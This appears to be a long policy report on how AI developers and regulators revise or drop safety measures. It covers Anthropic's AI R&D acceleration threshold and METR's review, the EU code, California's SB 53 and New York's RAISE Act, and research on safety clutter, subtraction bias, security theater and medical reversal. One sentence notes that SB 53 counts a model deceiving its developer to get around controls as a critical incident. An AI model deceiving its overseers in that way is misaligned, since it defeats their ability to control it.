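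Anthropic then changed its position in the filings for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares these filings. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only after the fact, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

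The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling. There is a good argument for counting expectations. A benchmark score shows how well past research went, so a developer that waits for a clear trend in scores will act after the acceleration has begun. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they know what was predicted, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when.

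### METR's outside check

Five days before that announcement, METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

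The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Whether the pace appears to have doubled therefore depends on the method. METR also warned that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a judgement about the overall pace still depends on tests that are becoming less informative.

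METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and the actual pace is about 1.7 times that. Anthropic's definition also requires the pace to be double what would be expected without AI, so on this reading METR's central figures fall somewhat short. The figures are uncertain enough that the definition may or may not have been met.

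METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. The public therefore gets a second opinion from people who saw the evidence. This is much better than the company's word alone, but the public can't check either opinion.

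### What the judgement can do that a test can't

Anthropic's move to overall judgement has had one clear success so far. In November, Anthropic judged that a threshold had been met, although a rule that required a current model to pass a fixed test would not yet have been satisfied. This makes it hard to argue that the company used its discretion to avoid the threshold.

However, crossing the threshold now has milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy, which could have forced a pause. Under version 3.4, the threshold calls for ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, and systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour. It also calls for better internal red-teaming, a goal Anthropic had already declared complete in October. The milder consequences may well have made Anthropic more honest about the threshold, as Karnofsky hoped, but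 Mowshowitz thinks the planned measures would not be enough even if Anthropic completed them all.

Fixed tests let outsiders see when a developer has moved the pass mark. Laws that use training compute as a trigger have the same advantage, though compute is only a rough guide to danger. When a developer relies on an overall judgement, it chooses the evidence, the baseline and when to announce the result. Anthropic made its announcement in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

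Anthropic must get an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold. It has declared the threshold met based on models it hasn't finished building, so the requirement may not apply until a Risk Report covers one of them.

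## What do laws require when a measure is dropped, and how do regulators retire their own rules?

The European Union, California and New York all have rules about how developers revise their safety frameworks, and all three let them remove measures. The rules differ in whom the developer has to tell, how soon, and whether it has to keep a minimum level of safety.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies don't have to sign the code. They can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

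A company that signs must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company has stopped following it. These grounds can include a safeguard that has become much less effective or probably will, or a serious incident or near miss, even if it involved a similar model rather than the company's own. The company must consider whether the framework will suit its models over the next 12 months, and record any times it didn't follow the framework.

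The code therefore requires a review when protection weakens, but not when a measure turns out to be unnecessary, so a company could keep a useless filter for years without breaching the code.

Whenever the company updates its framework, it must write a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Within five business days of its own internal approval, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company must publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

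The code explicitly allows companies to replace measures. Its preamble recommends recognising companies that achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means. A company may depart from the security controls listed in the code only if it uses alternatives that achieve the same objectives, and it must justify them in its Model Report, a document on the risks and protections of a particular model. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs appear only as examples of suitable safeguards, so a company can drop a filter without replacing it as long as the remaining risk is acceptable.

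### California and New York

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

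New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has the same 30-day rule, nearly word for word. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules.

| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer explains | How and why it updated the framework | Why it made a material modification | Why it made a material modification |
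| Deadline | 5 business days after internal approval | 30 days | 30 days |
| Who sees the new text | The AI Office in full, the public in summary if necessary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Who can enforce | The European Commission | The state Attorney General | The state Attorney General |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

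The fine in the EU column is for breaching the AI Act, since the code itself is voluntary.

The Commission gained the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls only on August 2, 2026, and SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 as the start of enforcement for models that were already on the market. Nobody can have enforced the New York law yet. California's law has applied since January 2026, but there appears to be no public case in California or the EU of a developer being penalized for how it revised its framework.

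Even California's maximum fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer covered by SB 53's framework duties, which apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger problem is that California can penalise a developer for breaking a promise in its framework, but not for making a weaker promise. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

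The EU code requires a company's framework to be "at least state-of-the-art" and the risks to be acceptable before the company goes ahead, which limits how far it can weaken its promises. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to a regulator and include a safety margin, partly to allow for people getting around its safeguards.

### Removing a useless filter

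Suppose a developer has an old keyword filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. The developer tests its safeguards with and without the filter and finds that a newer classifier stops every attack the filter stops. The filter also blocks legitimate questions from biologists. The developer has signed the EU code, earns more than $500 million a year and trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so both the European and Californian rules apply. Its framework names the filter. On Monday, March 1, 2027, its management approves a new version of the framework without the filter.

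In Europe, the developer has to decide whether removing the filter undermines its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. If so, it should complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before the change reaches users. If the filter does nothing, as the developer's tests suggest, the code doesn't clearly require a new Model Report. Companies normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

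The developer must send the AI Office its new framework, with a changelog, by March 8. It must also keep a current description of its safeguards and a record of its main safety decisions, and hand both over if the AI Office asks. So an official who doubted that the filter was useless could ask what the decision to drop it was based on.

In California, the developer should change its framework before switching off the filter. If it switches off the filter while the framework still promises one, it violates its own framework and could be fined.

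The developer then has to decide whether the change is material. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". Removing one redundant filter might not qualify, in which case the developer doesn't have to explain it. If it does qualify, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification on its website by March 31, but doesn't have to send them to a state agency. New York will require the same by then.

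The public may therefore get a one-sentence explanation such as "we removed a filter that duplicated a newer system". SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish the test results, which are the only evidence that the explanation is true. In Europe, a regulator can ask for the evidence, but the public might not see the explanation.

### A reason is not a list

Suppose the same revision also drops a promise to have outsiders test every new model. The developer publishes one justification, saying it removed outdated and duplicate measures to simplify the framework. This may well satisfy SB 53, which requires the developer to justify the modification but not to list what it changed. A reader who didn't compare the two versions would not know that the developer had dropped the promise of outside testing.

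Zhu calls the lack of a required list of changes the central gap in both the European and Californian rules. A justification explains why a framework changed, but readers need a list of what changed to check the developer's account against the text. The EU's "how and why" comes closer to a list, but the code doesn't require a separate entry for each change. In practice, the accounts developers have published so far clearly identify only about a third of their material changes.

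Zhu proposes that the law also require developers to list their changes. This should take little effort, because developers know what they have changed. New York's new office might be able to add this requirement without new legislation, because the RAISE Act allows it to consider additional publication requirements.

Companies seem to respond to the exact wording of these laws. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, and Zhu found that this promise follows the text of California's SB 53 almost word for word. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep old versions online, so readers may have to rely on outside archives and on monitors such as the Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

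### The threshold of 10^26 operations

All these Californian duties depend on a compute threshold that is itself a safety measure and may be going out of date. SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Larger developers must also meet the framework duties.

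Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are as powerful as older ones but needed less compute, while still catching the older, inefficient ones.

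The think tank puts the historical rate of improvement at a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months. If a certain level of ability took 10^26 operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, then t months later it would take

operations needed = 10^26 × 2^(−t/16)

By December 2026 this comes to about 5.5 × 10^25, so a developer could match the weakest model the law was meant to cover with little more than half the compute. After about four and a half years, it would need only a tenth.

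The threshold seems to be going out of date faster than that. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on December 4 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less", and reports that the figures include reinforcement learning. The figures should therefore be roughly comparable with what SB 53 counts.

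SB 53 can still apply to Anthropic. "Most" allows for larger models, and a commenter on the post thought that Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires the framework and transparency reports to cover only a developer's frontier models. If the developer in the example had trained its model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it could have removed the filter, or every filter, from that model without having to explain the change to California.

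Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). A lower threshold might not have covered it either, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, although it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

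When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the law's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. It's reassuring that Anthropic is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models, but the extra burden would probably be light because it already publishes much of what the law requires.

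The disclosure also weakens the argument that compute is easy to check. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much Anthropic used, and developers usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons. An outsider who thinks a model is above the threshold may be unable to prove it.

### Who can change the number

California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and recommend changes, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can adopt those changes.

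This is slow compared with the pace of AI. If legislators acted on the first report during 2027 and the new definition took effect in January 2028, the old one would have gone unchanged for 27 months. At the rate of improvement Reason Foundation gives, the compute needed for a given level of ability would have fallen to less than a third by then. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists a June 1, 2026 deadline for public comments, six months before Anthropic disclosed its figures.

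The department has to weigh conflicting criteria. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training a model, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on what a model can do would track danger better, but developers couldn't apply it in advance, and the tests would stop being useful, as others have. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would keep the definition simple and useful for somewhat longer. It would also cover weaker models, but the revenue condition would still exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

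New York's statute uses the same number. Starting in 2028, the new office will publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

The EU's threshold is lower and can be changed faster. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can amend this number itself to reflect, for example, better algorithms or hardware. The amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

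The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as models above it, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. California has no such procedure. The EU's approach gives officials more discretion, which companies may find less predictable, but it is less likely to miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently.

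### Repealed, rewritten or postponed

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which is no longer in force, also used the 10^26 threshold. It required developers to tell the federal government about models above that threshold, including how they had performed in safety tests. It also required the Commerce Department to update the technical definition regularly, so the federal threshold would have been easier to change than California's.

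President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another that described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. He told officials to find actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. He did not tell them to assess which measures had made anyone safer.

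There was little evidence to examine in any case. Biden's order had been in force for less than 15 months, and the Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting but not finished it. The administration that revoked the order objected to the burden and purpose of the rules, and those objections would apply whether or not the rules worked.

In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The Commission, which proposed the delay, argued that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, moved the start to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

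These duties had never applied, so nobody could have shown that they didn't work. The missing standards are a fair reason to wait, since companies might otherwise spend heavily on measures that conflict with the eventual standards. But the delay leaves people without the protection for another 12 to 16 months. The Commission also wanted to cut costs for business, so its reasons for the delay weren't purely technical.

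The European duties will begin on the new dates unless lawmakers act again, but the American reporting duty will return only if a president or Congress creates a new one.

New York rewrote its RAISE Act before the law took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected at the time that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed the main provisions and replaced them with text close to California's. Vague duties are hard to follow and enforce, so this was partly a judgement about whether the law would work, though again without any experience of it in use.

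Some of New York's cuts changed the substance of the law rather than clarifying it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists outside audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions dropped from earlier drafts. An early version of the bill, also from the New York State Senate, covered models made by distilling a frontier model, regardless of how much compute the distillation used. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a later version with a minimum compute cost of $5 million. The final text covers only models above 10^26 operations. The distillation clause could have covered some powerful models below that threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure nine months later suggests there are more such models than legislators assumed.

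The state laws may be struck down or overridden for reasons unrelated to safety. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. One standard would make compliance cheaper, but the order isn't evidence that any state duty has failed.

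### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This makes them review the rule, and a useless one can lapse without anyone campaigning against it. But a useful rule can also lapse if lawmakers are busy or can't agree. This is a serious drawback for rules about catastrophic risks, because years without a disaster can make a rule look unnecessary even when it's working.

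Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a sunset clause for its duties on developers. California relies instead on a mandatory review, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the reports as annual with no end date. The review covers only who is subject to the law, so nobody has to assess each year whether publishing frameworks and justifications makes AI safer. New York's office, by contrast, can recommend any update to the law. If legislators in either state ignore the recommendations, the existing rule stays in force.

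The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. It also contains something close to a sunset clause, though for a power of the Commission rather than a duty on companies. The Act gave the Commission the power to amend the 10^25 threshold for five years from August 2024, and this power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

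The experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice asked the Commission to present, when it published the final version, a way to review and update the safety chapter, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Their request makes sense because the code requires companies to keep up with the state of the art.

A rule can also end when a stated condition is met, so nobody has to guess a date in advance. Under the EU code, a company no longer has to protect a model against theft once the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. A thief would then gain little by stealing it.

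Under a similar provision in SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. If the federal rule later falls below that standard, the office must withdraw its permission, and the state's reporting duty applies again. The provision covers only incident reports, so it wouldn't restore a safeguard that a developer had removed by mistake.

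## Why do safety measures that do not work stay in place?

In California and New York, a rule about AI stays in force if legislators do nothing. Workplace safety measures likewise continue until somebody stops them. That person has to notice that a measure is useless and be willing to take the blame if something later goes wrong.

### Safety clutter

In 2018, the safety researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the actual work any safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises this theory and adds evidence from construction. The team held three day-long discussions with 29 experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours shadowing crews on 11 building sites.

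Rae and his co-authors divided clutter into duplication, generalisation and over-specification. Duplication means doing the same job more than once. On one building site, a crew heard about the dangers of heat in three meetings on the same day for the same task. Generalisation means applying a rule where the danger doesn't exist, such as making office staff follow the protocols for high-risk field work. Over-specification means turning a simple precaution into a bureaucratic procedure. One participant described an online hazard form that took 45 minutes to complete and had many steps that didn't apply to the job.

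Clutter builds up because safety tasks are easier to add than to remove, and organisations have far more occasions to add them. An accident, an audit or an ordinary meeting can produce a new form, but hardly any routine event prompts people to look for forms they could drop. In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a researcher in the same Australian group as Rae, calls the result a "ratchet effect".

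*Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) describes a company that made drivers fill out a form with their route and planned breaks before a trip and get a manager to sign it. A couple of years later, the company installed live tracking in its vehicles, and an operations centre monitored them around the clock, but drivers kept filling out the form. When Provan asked why, staff said they needed to know where people were going. He pointed out that they already knew, and they conceded that they probably didn't need the form any more.

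A double standard keeps clutter in place. Shire says that in all the organisations his group studied, managers demanded strong evidence before removing an activity but none before adding one. When a practice failed, they also tended to assume that workers had applied it badly. By that reasoning, no accident could count as evidence against the practice itself. Some doctors make similar excuses for a treatment that fails in a trial.

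There is more evidence that people consider some safety work useless than that it is useless. When Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023) surveyed healthcare staff in Britain and Australia for *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, frequent complaints included paperwork and duplication. Provan says that such clutter makes organisations less safe, partly because workers who see many pointless rules stop taking the important ones seriously. But Raheemy and colleagues, who didn't measure accidents, say that a causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence. They also point out that most safety practices have never been rigorously evaluated, so it's often hard to justify classing a practice as clutter or as useful.

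### Overlooking removal

Safety measures that don't work may also stay in place because removing something often doesn't occur to people. Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and two colleagues tested this tendency in a study published in *Nature* in 2021. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that the researchers gave 1,585 people eight tasks that could be solved by adding or removing something. One task was to make a pattern on a grid symmetrical by shading or erasing squares. Of 94 people, 73 added squares, 18 removed some, and three kept the same number.

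Those people might have thought of removing squares and preferred not to. To find out, the researchers offered 197 people a dollar to stabilise a Lego roof that rested on a single block in one corner. Each extra piece cost 10 cents. The cheapest solution was to take out the block, so that the roof sat flat on the pillar below. Of the 98 people who weren't told that removing pieces was free, 40 (41%) did this. The researchers told the other 99 that adding pieces cost money "but removing pieces is free", and 60 of them (61%) took out the block. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

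UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* explains that people in both groups knew removal was free when the researchers quizzed them, so the reminder probably worked by bringing the option to mind. In other experiments, people who had to do a second task at the same time were more likely to add. The team also counted the suggestions that an organisation's incoming leader had collected, and found eight ideas to add something for every idea to remove something.

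Fischer, Winter and colleagues argue in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (2021) that the experiments themselves encouraged adding. They note that the instructions said "add or subtract" but never "subtract or add", and that a Lego figure drew attention to the front of the tower, away from the block at the back. The grids also started with more empty squares than filled ones, though they concede that this can't explain why distraction made people add more.

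A partial replication, *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024), had mixed results. The researchers gave similar tasks to Swedish and American adults and to Swedish children. On neutral grids, the adults added no more than they removed. In the Lego task, a bias toward adding appeared only when the researchers grouped people who both added and removed pieces with those who only added. Swedish adults were more likely to remove things than American adults. However, changing the order of "add" and "take away" in the Lego instructions made no difference, which counts against one of Fischer's criticisms.

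The replication is weaker evidence against the original study than it looks. Only 55 adults did the Lego task, so the replication could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also told all of them that they could take bricks away, and a similar reminder had weakened the bias in the original study.

People probably do overlook removal in some settings, and asking "what could we stop doing?" takes almost no effort. But 39 of the 99 people who got the reminder still left the block in place, even though they had nothing to fear from removing it. Hal Arkes, a researcher on decision-making who was not involved in the study, told Science News that leaders make friends by adding people and money, whereas subtraction "has serious downsides."

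### The blame asymmetry

Suppose a safety measure is useless, so that an accident is equally likely with or without it. The manager who decides whether to keep it faces these outcomes:

| Decision | If an accident follows | If no accident follows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the measure | The manager can say that every precaution was in place | Nobody notices the wasted time |
| Remove the measure | People blame the manager, although the measure would not have helped | The manager gets a little credit for saving time |

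Let p be the chance of an accident, B the personal cost of the blame and C the personal value of the credit. Removing the measure benefits the manager only if

(1 − p)C > pB

A manager who removes a safety measure might gain credit worth $1,000 if no accident follows, but lose $200,000 in earnings from the blame if one does. If the chance of an accident is 1%, removal has an expected gain of $990 and an expected loss of $2,000. The manager will therefore keep the measure, even if it wastes $50,000 of staff time every year.

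These payoffs are modelled rather than measured, but practitioners describe the fear behind them. Provan says people who question a useless form are told that they don't care about safety, or that everyone will go to jail if an accident happens after the form is removed. He thinks both claims are false, but they still prevent a sensible discussion.

*Entries Tagged "security theater"*, a collection of posts from Schneier's blog on computer security, describes a public example from airport security. In 2018, CNN reported that the US Transportation Security Administration was considering ending screening at airports that serve only small planes. An internal group of 20 people had examined the idea without recommending it. They estimated that it would save $115 million a year, which the agency could spend on larger airports, but would slightly increase risk. Senator Charles Schumer wrote that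 it "boggles the mind" that the agency had such plans on paper at all. Schneier didn't know whether the idea was good, but predicted that politics would prevent it either way.

AI developers can also be blamed more for dropping a safety measure than for never adopting it. Anthropic drew far more criticism for giving up its pause commitment than Google DeepMind did for never making a comparable one. The example is imperfect, because the commitment may have been useful and some critics were angry about the broken promise rather than the lost protection. Still, other companies could conclude from the episode that it's safer to promise little.

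### Security theater

Useless measures can also survive because they reassure people. Schneier coined the term "security theater" in 2003, and his essay *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?* defines it as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. Mother Jones quotes one of his examples, the guards who check photo IDs in office buildings, though nobody has explained how this protects anyone. In his account, frightened people want something done to make them feel safe, and politicians want to respond to the crisis.

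Schneier later conceded that reassurance can be worth having. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital that put electronic tags on babies' ankles to prevent abductions. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000, and the rate had fallen sharply. The tags could hardly reduce a risk that small, but they were cheap and let parents relax when a nurse took their baby for a test. He defends security theater when people feel less safe than they are, because it brings their feelings closer to the facts. The tags also protected the hospital in court, where a jury might care more about a weeping mother than about abduction rates.

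This defence fails when people already feel safer than they are. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* describes a related problem raised by an audience member at one of Schneier's talks. If the threat grows, people may still feel safe and underestimate the danger. That is a bigger worry for AI than for maternity wards, because models keep getting more capable.

In a 2025 paper, Schneier and John Kelsey describe "rational astrologies", practices that people treat as effective for social or institutional reasons, despite little evidence that they work. A security designer may find it easier to follow an outdated rule than to persuade a boss to drop it. This could help keep rules like regular password changes or shoe removal at airports in place after they stop being useful. An organisation may also need to convince a regulator or jury that it did everything possible about a problem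 that has no good solution. AI developers could easily end up in this position, since people expect them to control risks that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

### How a growing list becomes theater

A list of safety measures that people add to but never remove from can turn into safety theater, even if every item was once a good idea. It starts when people add a measure after an incident. Workers on building sites told Raheemy and colleagues that after an accident, managers regularly add requirements or make everyone repeat their training without asking why the existing procedures didn't work.

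As a safety checklist grows, each item gets less attention. A crew with 30 minutes for safety checks can spend three minutes on each of ten items, but only thirty seconds on each of sixty. Raheemy and colleagues report a form with so many trivial checkboxes that they obscured the serious risks. Provan describes companies that required permits for dangerous jobs and then extended them to every job. Workers became quick at filling out permits and stopped treating the dangerous jobs differently. These observations by workers and consultants fit the arithmetic, but they don't measure how fast attention falls.

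People then start to check whether the list is complete rather than whether it works. The best evidence comes from a mining site where workers filled out a card before each job to identify hazards. Provan asked the managers how they knew the cards worked, and they said that people were filling them out. He then went through a month's worth with them, about 8,000 cards, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job needed doing, so the worker did it and went back to ticking boxes. This is only one site, and Provan told the story in a talk, but he counted the cards instead of asking people's opinions.

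*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) argues that safety work is mainly a performance and preventing injuries is only part of its purpose.

Finally, people take the length of the list as evidence of safety. This step is mostly inferred. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) identifies historical cases in which safety activities gave people unwarranted assurance. These cases support the general idea, but they don't show that longer lists are more reassuring. The order of the steps is also inferred, because the evidence comes from different workplaces rather than from one list tracked over time.

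None of this evidence comes from AI companies. *More is More* (2024) tests language models for a bias towards adding when they solve problems or write text, but it does not test the people who choose safeguards for those models. The history of AI frameworks has some parallels, such as the measures OpenAI added after the Hugging Face break-in and the frequent rounds of testing that Anthropic cut back.

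Zhu found that developers often weaken or remove commitments in their frameworks. They have a strong reason to do so, since a safeguard can delay a company's product or put it behind a rival. Measures that don't work seem more likely to persist in internal routines, such as sign-offs and standard sets of tests, because dropping one saves too little for anyone to bother and outsiders can't see these routines.

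### The case for keeping doubtful measures

Rae says on The Safety of Work podcast that if two activities perform the same function, at least one of them is unnecessary. This is true of two forms that record the same facts, but not of two safeguards that sometimes fail, as in the earlier example of two filters.

Safety researchers disagree about how much weight to give such layers. *The Emperor has no clothes position paper* (2022) criticises the newer school of thought that Dekker belongs to and contrasts it with the older tradition of defence in depth. It quotes a description of the newer approach as operating "as close as possible to the boundaries of failure". Clutter research comes from one side of this dispute, which is a reason to be cautious about removing a layer based on that research.

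The argument for layers is stronger for automated safeguards than for paperwork. A tenth form can make people read the other nine less carefully, so it may weaken the overall protection. Classifiers don't have this problem, though each added one uses computing power and may block harmless requests. Alerts that staff have to investigate are more like forms, because too many would leave staff with too little attention for the serious ones.

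A weak measure may also deter people from trying. Schneier argued this in 2022 about vaccine cards, which were easy to forge. Every news story about someone getting arrested for a fake card made the next person less likely to cheat, and the system could tolerate the few who did. People who never try leave no record, so a filter that blocks few attacks might be either useless or an excellent deterrent.

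When attacks are rare, waiting doesn't settle whether a measure works. Suppose the chance of an attack would be 2% a year without the measure. The chance of ten years with no attack would then be about 82% without the measure and 100% with a perfect one, so a quiet decade is only slight evidence that the measure works. But the same reasoning could be used to defend a useless measure, so anyone who defends a measure as a deterrent should be able to say whom it deters and how those people know about it.

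The English writer G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known advice against hasty removal in his 1929 book *The Thing*. He imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road and wants to remove it because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would refuse permission until the reformer could explain what the fence was for. This advice fits the finding by Raheemy and colleagues that clutter often began as a solution to a real problem. Someone who knows what the problem was can check whether it still exists.

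Provan's example of the journey form shows how easy it is to overlook part of what a safety measure does. Live tracking replaced the form as a way to locate drivers. But the form also made drivers plan their breaks, and tracking alone doesn't make them do that. Planning breaks might have kept some of them from driving while tired. Drivers may have ignored the breaks they wrote down, but the company could have found out by asking them.

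Chesterton's advice becomes unreasonable if it puts the whole burden on the person who wants to remove something. When nobody recorded why a measure exists, following the advice strictly would mean keeping it forever. The original reason may also have had nothing to do with safety, as with a form that exists mainly to protect managers in court. Chesterton asked the reformer to understand why the fence was there, which is a lower standard than the one Shire found among managers, who demanded proof that a measure was useless.

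## How does medicine drop practices that trials have shown not to work?

Medical researchers can often provide the kind of proof that Shire's managers demanded. In a randomised trial, they decide by chance which patients get a treatment, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the treatment. Such trials have found no benefit from hundreds of practices that doctors already used. Some doctors dropped these practices within months, but others continued them for years.

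### Reversal and replacement

Doctors may drop a medical practice for either of two reasons. In a replacement, a new treatment works better than the current one, and doctors switch. In a medical reversal, a better trial shows that an accepted practice is no better than what came before it or than doing less. Unlike a replaced treatment, which may have worked well, a reversed practice probably never helped, and doctors often have nothing to use instead.

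In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) counted both kinds of change in one leading journal. They read every original article it published from 2001 to 2010 and found 1,344 that assessed a medical practice.

| What the study tested | Result | Number of articles |
|---|---|---|
| New practice | Better than current care (replacement) | 756 |
| New practice | No better than current care | 165 |
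| New practice | Inconclusive | 60 |
| Established practice | Better than a lesser standard (reaffirmation) | 138 |
| Established practice | No better than a lesser standard (reversal) | 146 |
| Established practice | Inconclusive | 79 |

Replacements were five times as common as reversals, mainly because researchers prefer to study new treatments. But 40% of the 363 articles that tested an established practice contradicted it.

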